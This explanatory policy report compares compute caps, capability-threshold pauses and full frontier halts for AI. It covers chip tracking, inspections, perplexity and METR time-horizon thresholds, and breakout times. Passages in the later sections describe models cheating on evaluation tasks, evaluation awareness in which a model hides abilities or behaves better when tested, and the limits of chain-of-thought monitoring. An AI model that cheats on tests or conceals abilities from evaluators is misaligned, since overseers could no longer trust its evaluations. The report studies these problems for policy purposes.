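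New chips are easier to track because TSMC has about 90 per cent of the market for manufacturing the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate the specialised memory that AI chips need. The Coalition Technical Body would track each AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and any factory it could not monitor would have to stop making them. Members could normally buy chips from one another but non-members normally could not, which would give other countries a reason to join. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, could not easily sign a treaty alongside China. The proposed solution is to copy Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear inspections, which it accepts through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) without belonging to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

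Governments also need to know what people are doing with declared chips. Lee (2025) estimated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, published by Epoch AI, that the biggest site could complete more than 20 such runs each month. At that rate, it could pass 10²⁴ operations in under two hours. Weekly inspections would be too infrequent to catch this, so the draft agreement requires continuous monitoring on site.

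With current methods, chips exchange much more data in training than in inference, so slow cables between them would permit inference but make large-scale training impractical. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the declared work to check whether the operator had described it truthfully. Chips that monitored themselves would make verification less intrusive, but Scher and colleagues expect that versions able to resist tampering by a government would take two to five years to develop. Until then, owners would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify.

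The draft agreement allows up to 20 inspections of suspected secret sites a year in each country, at 24 hours' notice. Each inspection needs the approval of the whole council, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own territory. The draft relies on spy satellites, whistleblowers and informal pressure to make up for this. As a last resort, a member could sabotage or bomb a data centre if it had credible evidence that the site was being used to build superintelligence, and the other members would agree not to retaliate if the attack was proportionate. By signing, the United States would accept in principle that China could lawfully attack a data centre on American soil.

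A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters. This would make the agreement more durable, because a country that left would need longer to train a model above the cap. It would also make the agreement harder to sign, since a government could not leave with its AI industry intact if relations soured.

### How better algorithms erode a cap

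Even perfect control of chips would not keep capabilities fixed, because developers learn to get more from each operation. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, then after ln 50 ÷ ln r years a run of 10²⁵ operations can achieve what a run of 5 × 10²⁶ could at the start. The table also gives the time for a run of 10²⁴, which is 500 times smaller than the 5 × 10²⁶ run.

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | 10²⁵ matches a former 5 × 10²⁶ after | 10²⁴ matches a former 5 × 10²⁶ after |
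|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.6 years | 5.7 years |
| 6 times | 2.2 years | 3.5 years |
| 16 times | 1.4 years | 2.2 years |
| 60 times | 1.0 year | 1.5 years |

*The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) reports a range of estimates that runs from the lowest rate to the highest, and the other two rates are illustrative values in between. Scher and colleagues use the lowest, which comes from a 2024 study of language models, and the eight-month halving time that Carlsmith cites is almost the same. The highest yearly rate is twenty times the lowest. A cap of 10²⁵ would keep new models below the level of Grok 4 for most of a presidential term at the lowest rate, and for about a year at the highest. Making the cap ten times stricter adds two years in the first case and less than seven months in the second.

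All of these rates come from a period without a cap. Companies have been "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments", as one researcher puts it in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and nobody has measured how much a cap would slow progress by restricting those experiments. The rates are also averages, and some progress comes in sudden jumps. According to the 2024 study, the transformer design behind today's language models cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to roughly two years of progress.

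The danger is that the cap keeps eroding after developers can match Grok 4, until they can legally train models more capable than any yet built. Matching Grok 4 would not itself be a disaster, because it already exists. Transformer reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which were smaller.

Gains in training efficiency also undermine the limit on hidden clusters. If training becomes three times more efficient each year, five chips can do after one year what 16 could do at the start, and after three years one chip is more than enough. To preserve the original protection, inspectors would then have to track every H100 in the world. With further progress, they would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable.

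### Lowering the cap or restricting research

Regulators can counter erosion by lowering the cap, and several laws and proposals allow for this. The European Commission can revise the thresholds in the AI Act without a new law. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using broad capability tests to decide how far to lower a cap. If a new model needed only 3 × 10²⁴ operations to match the scores of earlier models that had used 10²⁵, regulators could lower the cap to 3 × 10²⁴. They would add a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

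Lowering the cap repeatedly would bring back some of the problems that a cap was supposed to avoid. A company that found a more efficient method would have a reason to keep it secret, or to make its model perform badly on the tests, because revealing the method might lead to a lower limit. Repeated cuts would also make it hard for businesses and universities to plan. A university that bought a cluster legally could find two years later that it needed inspectors on site, and each cut would turn more small organisations against the halt.

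Scher and colleagues would slow the erosion directly by restricting research. Their draft agreement covers methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and ways to spread training across many undeclared sites. It also covers the design of faster or more efficient AI chips and better ways to manufacture them. A division of the Coalition Technical Body would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general capabilities.

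The restriction on spreading training across small clusters addresses an obvious way around the cluster limit. A hundred hidden clusters of 16 H100s could together reach 10²⁴ operations in about 18 days if they lost no time exchanging data over the internet. In practice they would lose a good deal of time, but Barnett points out that AI companies and smaller groups keep publishing ways to reduce the loss. He suggests limiting the memory of undeclared clusters, lowering their size limit further, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, which would extend surveillance to networks everyone uses.

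Inspectors would enforce the research limits by interviewing scientists, tracking their employment and placing auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Watching that many people is feasible, but the top AI conferences draw about 70,000 attendees. Scher and colleagues also concede that a handful of people working on a different approach to AI with ordinary computers might escape notice.

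Adding research limits and a ban on better AI chips to a training cap would provoke strong political opposition. A cap inconveniences the few companies that can afford large training runs, while research limits affect professors and students who have never trained a large model. In the United States, research limits would also invite a First Amendment challenge. Since 1946, the law has treated certain nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment anyone produces it, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether that is constitutional. The government dropped its best-known case, against a magazine that planned to describe how a hydrogen bomb works, before the Court could rule. The chip ban would hurt Nvidia, which could keep selling its current designs but not develop the improved ones its customers are waiting for. Nvidia might tolerate a training cap alone, since companies would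 still need its chips for inference.

The paper calls restricting research "normally a bad idea" but defends it as unavoidable. Without it, a cap meant to last for decades would probably fail. The case is weaker for a cap meant to last a year or two. At the slow rate of progress, the computing power needed to reach a given capability would fall by less than a factor of ten in two years, and governments could allow for that by setting the cap ten times lower from the start. At the fast rate, it would fall by a factor of 3,600 over the same period.

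### Gains after training

A company can also improve a finished model by training it further, giving it better tools or letting it work longer on each problem. The draft agreement directly limits only further training. For a model the size of Grok 4, the permitted 10²³ operations would be one five-thousandth of those used in the original training, so the company could make small corrections but not a major upgrade. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a new method could make this little training much more powerful, perhaps with little warning.

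A model can perform better without further training if it is allowed to work longer. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 use extra computing power to work through a question before answering it. This weakens the link between training and ability so much that Epoch AI does not use o1's test scores to estimate how much computing power went into training it. Under the draft agreement, a company could use any amount of computing power to run an existing model, provided that the chips were in a declared data centre.

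Barnett sees one reason for optimism here. A model that becomes dangerous only when it uses a great deal of computing power would need a large cluster, which inspectors would already be watching. But they would be checking that the chips were not training a model, and to stop dangerous inference they would have to know which model was running and perhaps what it was working on. That would expose customers' private data, companies' plans and military secrets, possibly to a rival government. With these checks, the cap would also lose one of its main political advantages, that it leaves people free to use the AI they already have.

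### When a cap would come too late

In a paper published in August 2026, Barnett examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so. He identifies 15 ways, including smuggled chips, better algorithms, company lobbying and war between the United States and China. Barnett works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and helped write the draft agreement, so his paper is not independent support for the agreement's design, but he is frank about how that design could fail.

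The most serious risk is that someone trains a dangerous model before the cap takes effect. Barnett includes models that could cause a catastrophe themselves and those that could greatly help to develop such a model. Training one may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models occupy about a terabyte, and 16 H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory between them. A cluster small enough to remain undeclared could therefore hold a copy of a model that the cap was meant to prevent.

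Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because developers make many copies during training and cannot prove to another government that they have destroyed them all. The governments would also have to monitor inference, even on small clusters. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to require this. If the sponsors of the Sanders–Casar bill are right about what current models can do, a cap on training alone may no longer be enough.

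Barnett rates advances in algorithms and the creation of dangerous models as almost impossible to reverse, but considers company influence and governments' refusal to accept inspections reversible. A government that waits for public opinion to change may therefore get the votes for a cap only after a cap has stopped working. Barnett admits that nobody knows where the point of no return lies. He takes this as a reason to act early, but it also makes politicians harder to persuade, because they would have to accept the drawbacks of a cap now to meet a deadline that nobody can specify.

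His immediate proposals are modest for this reason. Governments would require new chips to report their location, encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, and limit chip-making equipment to a few countries. They would also require developers to report what their models can do. These measures would not stop anyone from training a model, so they should be easier to adopt than a cap, though small buyers would lose some independence and equipment makers some sales.

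Scher and colleagues also describe how the United States and China might approach their full agreement in stages, though they present this as one possible path and not a recommendation:

- The two countries issue a joint declaration on responsible AI, promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
- They open secure lines of communication, exchange confidential information about their most important AI systems and data centres, and give notice of large training runs.
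- They negotiate the cap and the research limits, and test ways to verify them.
- They put the agreement into force and bring in other countries.
- They use the time gained to work on safety and the social effects of superintelligence, and build it only when they have solved those problems.

The first two stages require little of companies and could build some of the trust needed for inspections, but they postpone the hardest concessions. According to the plan, the full agreement would give up some of AI's benefits and the American lead, risk leaking secrets, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. The plan has no dates, and the longer governments take to agree, the lower the cap would have to be as training becomes more efficient. If training became six times more efficient each year and they took three years to agree, a run of 10²⁴ operations would by then achieve what had taken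 about 2 × 10²⁶ at the start. They would need a cap more than 200 times lower to get the protection they had first discussed.

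## Pausing models beyond a set capability

A capability pause limits what a model can do, whereas a compute cap limits the computation used to train it and so weakens as training becomes more efficient. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon exceeds a capability limit whether its training took 10²⁶ operations or 10²³, while a much larger model that only forecasts the weather does not. But somebody has to measure the ability, and the result has to be convincing enough for a government to stop a company's most valuable project.

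### How a capability pause works

AI companies already have a voluntary version of this, known as if-then commitments. A company promises that if a model shows a certain dangerous ability, then it will add certain safeguards or stop. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares these commitments to a minimum viable product, an early version that a firm puts out in order to find its faults. He concedes that many are vague and thinly justified, and expects companies to keep revising them. A binding rule would turn the promise into five steps:

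1. Choose a dangerous ability. Companies have done most of this so far. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have set thresholds for cyberattacks, biological weapons and self-replication, as Newman, Raman and colleagues noted in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (2025). They want governments, academics and civil society to share the decision.
2. Choose a test and a level. Evaluators cannot ask a model to make a real weapon, so they use substitutes such as questions about laboratory work. A regulator could write the tests or approve the company's choice.
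3. Test during and after training. The developer has to go first, since nobody else has the unfinished model, and outside evaluators can then repeat the tests.
4. Stop if the model passes the level. A regulator would order this under a law. Under a voluntary agreement, the company would have to stop itself.
5. Resume once the developer has shown the regulator, or the other parties to the agreement, that its safeguards are good enough.

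Companies have reached some of the capability levels they set themselves without stopping. In spring 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the company's early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protection against theft and against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. According to Newman and colleagues, neither company withheld its model.

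### The two proposals of 30 November 2026

Amodei and OpenAI published their plans within hours of each other. The law Amodei wants has five principles and would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. These companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model when they began training it, when they began using it internally, and before they released it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access.

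The other two principles would slow development directly. One is the power to block models that pass capability thresholds without matching safeguards, and the other is the waiting period of 60 to 90 days. The waiting period would apply only to significantly more capable models, and an agency could extend it, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

Amodei wants the wait to distinguish full recursive self-improvement from the routine uses of AI in research that companies have relied on for years. The wait would give researchers time to study the new model. Gupta quotes him in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* comparing it to a "control rod", the device that slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

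In OpenAI's post, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman begin with "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman expects monitoring and alignment to constrain progress first, but thinks society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should be.

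Their second principle is the series of capability thresholds. The first would be based on monitorability, or how well people can tell what a model is doing. OpenAI says monitoring has become harder as its models have improved. It also complains that it has to make safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors follow comparable standards. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

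| Step | Amodei's law | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the model | Company, then a government agency or licensed testers | Companies, using perplexity and other tests |
| Check the company's account | Evaluators inside the company | Not specified |
| Enforce a stop | Government | Not specified |
| Condition for resuming | Safety and security that match the capability | Sufficient safeguards, beginning with monitorability |

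### Why these are conditional brakes

Neither plan would stop frontier development outright. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and OpenAI considers it imperative to keep building smarter AI. A company below the threshold could continue as before, and one above it could resume after satisfying the condition. The waiting period would end without the company having to prove anything, unless the agency extended it.

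The wait would delay AI progress less than its length suggests. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effect of a 60-to-90-day wait on every improved model, starting in January 2027. The median delay was about two months for AI that could fully automate AI research, and three and a half to five months for AI that could do nearly all white-collar work. He stresses that these estimates are very uncertain.

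Anthropic's own 14-day wait would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks if the company kept to it throughout. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this wait hopelessly short. He supposes that six more generations of models might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous capabilities. Six 14-day waits would delay progress by 84 days only if all progress stopped during each wait, but a company could continue research with its older models.

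Anthropic has also postponed pretraining, the main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, but has continued smaller-scale research. Lifland estimates that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. In September, Amodei hoped for an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability. On Lifland's figures, the waiting period would provide less than half of even a one-year delay, so most of the delay would have to come from the capability thresholds.

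How long a threshold delays development depends on what a company must show to resume. If it only had to publish a risk report, it might lose a few weeks. Under the much stricter condition in *We're not ready*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay on pausing, developers could take another step only when it was clear how to do so with negligible risk of catastrophe, and would then have to pause again. The essay suggests this sequence might last decades. With a condition that strict, a capability pause could amount to a frontier halt for most of its duration.

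A capability threshold may be easy to adopt because companies can assume that they will meet the condition, while safety campaigners can assume that nobody will. Their disagreement would become apparent when a model passed the threshold, after its developer had paid for most of the training and promised the product to customers.

Voluntary commitments have already come under this kind of pressure. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reports a complaint from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, that the third version of Anthropic's scaling policy abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. A law would be harder to abandon, but the government would face similar pressure to declare the safeguards sufficient.

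### Perplexity as a threshold

To measure perplexity, evaluators give a model text it has not seen in training and record the probability p it assigned to each actual next token. The average of −ln p is the log-perplexity L, and the perplexity is eᴸ. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so a lower perplexity is better.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which Pachocki published on 22 November, gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be, so a regulator who set the limit at 0.70 could not say which danger it was meant to prevent.

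OpenAI's chief scientist proposes that companies agree not to cross a first limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that he did not specify the milestone or how to measure it.

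Pachocki acknowledges four weaknesses of the measure. The most immediate is that companies are hard to compare, because they train and test on different data and divide text into tokens in different ways. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss (the sum of −ln p) of 200. If the first divides the passage into 250 tokens and the second into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 1.00 respectively. The first would look like a recent model and the second like GPT-3.5. Regulators could correct for this by dividing the loss by the number of characters instead, but they would still need a common test.

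OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, which outsiders cannot inspect. Microsoft reported that its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on the same dataset, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開、2027年の技術革新ラッシュを見据え開発制限を提唱* (2026). Companies can evidently share a test when they want to. But a company that had the text could train a model on it to get a better score without making the model more capable, or use a different version of the test to get a worse score. To prevent this, a neutral body would have to keep the text secret and run the test itself.

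The second weakness is that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. It can rank models, but it offers no obvious way to measure how far a model exceeds a person, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit.

Perplexity also misses improvements made after pretraining, including step-by-step reasoning, which is a more serious problem for a legal limit. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit slightly beyond GPT-4's score could have let OpenAI develop most of the models it released in that time, including its first reasoning models.

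Finally, some text is inherently unpredictable, so the score has a floor above zero, but nobody knows where it is. If the floor were 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38 per cent of the avoidable error. If it were 0.30, the same fall would remove only 13 per cent. Pachocki expects smaller gains to produce larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor, in which case the same fall in perplexity would add more danger the closer a model was to the floor.

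Perplexity has a practical advantage over most capability tests because developers can forecast it before a training run and track it during the run, so they could stop before the model crossed the limit. Perplexity would work best as an early warning, alongside tests of what the model can do after further training.

### One model with three scores

METR, the non-profit that Amodei suggested as a possible embedded evaluator, tests models on tasks much closer to real work. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In June 2026, METR reported a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating by the model. If a law had required a pause at 24 hours, the model would have been under the limit by the first figure and well over it by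 the other two.

The figures vary so much partly because of how evaluators calculate a time horizon. They fit a curve to the results. In a simple version, a model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is 1 ÷ (1 + t/h), where h is the time horizon. On this curve, horizons of about 11, 71 and 270 hours correspond to success rates of 41, 82 and 94 per cent on 16-hour tasks. Once a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, a few disputed results can multiply its horizon.

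The drafters of a law would have to decide in advance how to score a model that cheats on a test. One reason to count cheating as a failure is that the model has not shown it can do the task. But then a developer would benefit if its model cheated often, since cheating would lower the model's official score. Counting cheating as a success avoids this, but regulators might then stop a company because its model found a flaw in the test. Regulators could repeat the disputed tasks with the flaws removed, but a capable model might find others.

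METR says its current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons beyond 16 hours, even when models don't cheat. Two of the three results for GPT-5.6 Sol are above that, and so is the hypothetical legal limit. Regulators could set the limit below 16 hours, which would halt more work, or wait for evaluators to develop longer tasks. Developing them would be slow, because someone has to find out how long each task takes a skilled person.

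### Models that recognise a test

A score is also misleading if a model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The model might hide a dangerous ability or just behave better than it would in ordinary use. Pachocki expects evaluation awareness to increase in the next generation of models, while the main methods for checking alignment become less reliable.

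Further training may expose a model's hidden abilities, but hidden intentions are harder to detect and matter more as models improve. For years, companies could argue that a model was safe because it could not do anything very dangerous. In January 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported researchers' warnings that this argument would soon fail. Once a model can do serious harm, its developer has to show that the model will not do so under supervision.

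A capability pause stops development when there is evidence that a model has reached the set capability, and lets it resume when there is evidence that the model's safeguards work. The evidence for resuming is weaker, because a model that recognises a test of its safeguards can pass by cooperating. Evaluators could make tests more realistic, examine the model's internal workings or study records of how it behaves in the company's daily work. Access to those records is a good reason to have evaluators inside companies, but Mowshowitz says companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

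### Staying just below the limit

A hard threshold gives developers a reason to score just below it. Under a 24-hour limit, a company whose model scored 23 hours could continue training, while one whose model scored 25 would have to stop. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, reports Amodei's observation that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that had to stop could lose its lead. It could avoid this without lying if it tested an early version, gave the model fewer tools or postponed the upgrade likely to take it over the limit.

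Mowshowitz has a similar worry about mandatory risk reports, because he cannot see how to specify one that would be hard for a determined company to game. The waiting period would invite disputes about the purpose of research. Anthropic's version exempts safety and security work, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company itself decides which work counts. Outsiders cannot check the six-week delay, since they never saw the original schedule.

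Regulators could respond by setting the trigger well below the dangerous level. Suppose that time horizons double every four months and regulators test models every six months. A model's time horizon could grow by a factor of about 2.8 between tests, so regulators would have to act at about 8.5 hours to stop it before it reached 24. GPT-5.6 Sol would exceed that trigger even on its lowest score, so the argument over cheating would not affect whether the halt applied to it. But the lower trigger would make the halt much broader than the 24-hour limit suggests.

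### Inspecting a rival's unreleased models

These problems would be worse in an agreement between the United States and China. Inspectors can count chips without learning much about a model, but they have to use the model to test its capabilities. An American inspector who tested an unreleased Chinese model's hacking ability would learn what China could do in a cyberwar, and a Chinese inspector testing an American model would learn the same about the United States. If American companies hesitate to show their secrets to evaluators they have invited, neither government is likely to show its secrets to a rival.

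The inspectors would also have to confirm that they had seen the best model, because a government could show them a weaker one and keep the stronger one on a separate cluster. To rule this out, they would need to account for the chips and check how they had been used, which is most of what enforcing a compute cap requires. A capability pause can replace a compute cap within one country, but between rivals it would probably require chip monitoring too.

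Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. He supports giving the US government power to block models, although he expects its decisions to be contentious because the science of risk assessment is so immature. He prefers to slow development by capping the computing power that companies use for AI research.

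### The case for measuring capability anyway

The main reply to these objections is that even a flawed measure of capability may be better than an exact measure of training compute. People fear what a model can do, and training compute is an increasingly poor guide to that. In his post on perplexity, Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure but considers it much better than compute alone, because so much recent progress comes from efficiency.

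A capability rule also spares more harmless work than a low compute cap would. A hospital group could train a very large model to read scans without asking an inspector for an exemption, as long as the model showed none of the listed abilities. Under a low compute cap, it would have to get permission or give up the project. This should make a capability pause less threatening to industries outside AI and to universities that would otherwise face limits on their research.

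A ban on models that can help a novice make a biological weapon would not need to change as algorithms improved, whereas regulators would have to keep lowering a compute cap. The ban would also cover a model that gained this ability after its original training.

The tests would need frequent replacement. Transformer reported that models reached human-level performance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, within a year of its release in 2023. LAB-Bench, a test of biological research skills, came out in July 2024, and by September an OpenAI model had scored 75 per cent at correcting errors in laboratory instructions, close to the 79 per cent of human experts. A legislature could let an agency choose the tests, but the agency would then have considerable power to broaden or narrow the halt.

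More efficient training creates another gap, because Amodei's law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. A smaller developer might eventually build a model with the same dangerous ability after the leaders had moved far ahead. Regulators could use a compute threshold to decide which models to test and a capability threshold to decide which ones to stop. They would have to keep lowering the compute threshold, but most of the newly covered developers would face only a test, so they would have less reason to oppose the change than if it stopped their work.

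## Halting all frontier development

A capability pause requires someone to judge which abilities are dangerous and whether a company's safeguards are good enough. A frontier halt avoids both judgements by forbidding every model more advanced than today's best. Supporters think this simplicity would make a halt easier to enforce. Critics say legislators are unlikely to pass anything so broad, and that the version they did pass might leave the world less safe.

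### Three versions of a frontier halt

Governments could freeze AI at today's level of capability, stop the construction of AI data centres, or dismantle the industry that makes AI chips.

A freeze, such as the AI Futures Project's stopgap, lets people keep using today's chatbots and coding assistants. *AI breakout time*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2026, notes that a freeze could hold each company at its own level or let the others catch up with the leader. Trailing companies would presumably prefer to catch up, but the leader would then lose its advantage.

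A construction ban also leaves existing models running and lets companies train better ones in the data centres they already have. It slows frontier development only by limiting how much computing power companies can add.

David Krueger goes much further in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, which proposes an international agreement to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. Krueger is a former Cambridge professor who helped to establish the UK's AI Safety Institute, according to Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* Under his proposal, governments could buy out the companies and pay people to hand in unregistered chips, perhaps at well above the market price. They might also have to watch former employees in case they started again in secret.

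Krueger expects consumers to lose little except AI, because phones and laptops have not improved much in recent years. But that loss would be large, because the models behind popular services run in data centres. Most everyday use of AI would end, apart from small models that people can run on their own computers. Krueger also does not say how TSMC, which makes chips for both phones and AI, would keep supplying phone chips.

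### Why stopping might be easier than regulating

In *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it*, Krueger argues that dismantling the supply chain is the easiest way to reduce the risk from AI to an acceptable level. He compares it with an agreement between the United States and China that lets AI development continue in authorised directions.

Under an agreement to halt all frontier development, inspectors would have to make sure that nobody was using a significant share of the world's computing power for prohibited work. They would need to know where the chips were, even as factories kept making more. If an American shipment of chips went missing by accident, China would have to take the American government's word that it was an accident, or the agreement might collapse.

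Inspectors would also have to tell lawful computation from unlawful. The simplest rule would let people run existing models and forbid all further training. However, a company could still use an existing model to automate research, or make it more powerful by giving it better tools. Inspectors could restrict what people asked the model to do, but a user could split a forbidden task into many innocent-looking requests.

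A looser rule would require the two countries to agree on which new models were safe. That would bring back the testing problems of a capability pause, and each country would also favour tests that suited its own models. Krueger thinks negotiators could resolve differences over what counts as safe, but every judgement call could stall the talks.

A government that kept its chips and models could renounce the agreement and use them as it liked. Training a more powerful model might take months, which Krueger considers too short to settle a tense security dispute. If it only had to fine-tune an existing model or put it to a forbidden use, its rival might have days, or even seconds, to respond. A violator without chips or factories would have to rebuild the supply chain first, which would probably give other countries years to negotiate.

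This argument supports dismantling the supply chain much more than it supports the other frontier halts. Under a freeze, inspectors would still have to distinguish running a model from improving it. A construction ban is easier to check, because a large building site is hard to hide, but it still permits the training that worries Krueger.

### Breakout time under each halt

A freeze becomes easier to break if chips keep accumulating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. At first the follower gets about 81 per cent of its progress by learning from the leader. It has less to learn as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

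In the model, computing power doubles every six months. After a two-year pause, each country has 16 times as much, which makes its own research four times as fast. A follower that secretly resumed work would then reach the leader's level in 5.7 months. The time falls by about half, rather than three-quarters, because extra chips do not help the follower learn from the leader any faster.

Gan then compares the cost of monitoring closely enough to deter cheating with what each country gains from the pause. In the main example, cooperation stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, when the catch-up time drops below 6.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the period of worthwhile cooperation to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. These inputs are illustrative, so the exact durations mean little. But a freeze that lets chips accumulate will become harder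 to sustain unless monitoring gets cheaper or the countries respond faster.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes a more extreme case. Plan A is the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal in which the United States and China pause software progress from about 2030 but keep adding computing power. The project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power would make runaway self-improvement about five times faster. Forethought calculates that computing power would grow 100-fold by 2033 and 10,000-fold by 2040. If the deal collapsed, self-improvement that would have taken a year without the added computing power would take about two weeks in 2033 (5² = 25 times faster) and less than a day in 2040 (5⁴ = 625 times faster).

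To deter this, Plan A would put each country's data centres within easy reach of the other's weapons, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Forethought doubts that either government would actually attack, since it would expect to lose its own data centres in return. Forethought leans towards the opposite approach of banning new computing power and chip factories while letting software advance slowly.

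Under a construction ban, a defector would first have to build a data centre. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and that the fastest plan for a gigawatt site allows 12 months. Lengthening this breakout time requires controlling chip factories too. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a commentary on a draft treaty from the website If Anyone Builds It, notes that AI chips typically last only a few years, but a factory can keep making them for much longer.

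The estimates in the table measure different things. A model trained with slightly more than 10²⁴ operations would be no better than many existing models, whereas a follower that caught up with the leader would change the balance of power. The last estimate combines Krueger's with the decade or more that Scher and colleagues suggest.

| Halt | What a defector would still have | How long breakout might take |
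|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence-only ban or capability pause | Chips, and models just below the limit | Months to train a new model, or days to modify an old one |
| Compute cap with monitored chips | Chips in declared data centres | Hours to pass 10²⁴ operations at the largest site |
| Freeze at today's level | Today's models and a growing stock of chips | 12 months for a follower to catch up, or 5.7 after a two-year pause |
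| Ban on building data centres | Existing data centres and chip factories | 4 to 12 months to build a new site |
| Dismantled supply chain | Engineers and published research | Years, perhaps a decade or more |

*AI breakout time* proposes choosing the breakout time first and designing the halt around it. This approach is based on the old nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. For AI, the essay recommends two to three years, because progress is so hard to predict that an estimated three years might turn out to be one. It estimates that full recursive self-improvement is only one or two years away, so a freeze at today's level would come too late. It therefore suggests destroying the most capable existing models.

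Deletion might be necessary even if few chips remain. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that once AI systems can automate AI research, breakout could happen very quickly, even with limited computing power. It adds that verifying the deletion of such systems looks difficult. A hidden copy would weaken Krueger's case, because a defector with that copy and some leftover chips might not need to rebuild the whole supply chain.

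### Easier to enforce or easier to win?

Krueger deliberately leaves political obstacles out of his comparison. He thinks people should first work out what ought to happen and then try to achieve it. He also claims it is incoherent to say that stopping AI is too hard and that governments should instead regulate it some other way.

When a reader asked Krueger where he drew the line between politics and incentives, he answered that he imagines a magic wand that gets a policy adopted but cannot control how people behave afterwards. The reader objected that a policy can be hard for reasons other than enforcement. A person could coherently believe that a full stop would be easier to police but much harder to pass, and prefer regulation for that reason. The objection is sound, because Krueger's argument shows at most that dismantling the supply chain would be easier to enforce than regulation,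 and does not address whether governments would agree to dismantle it.

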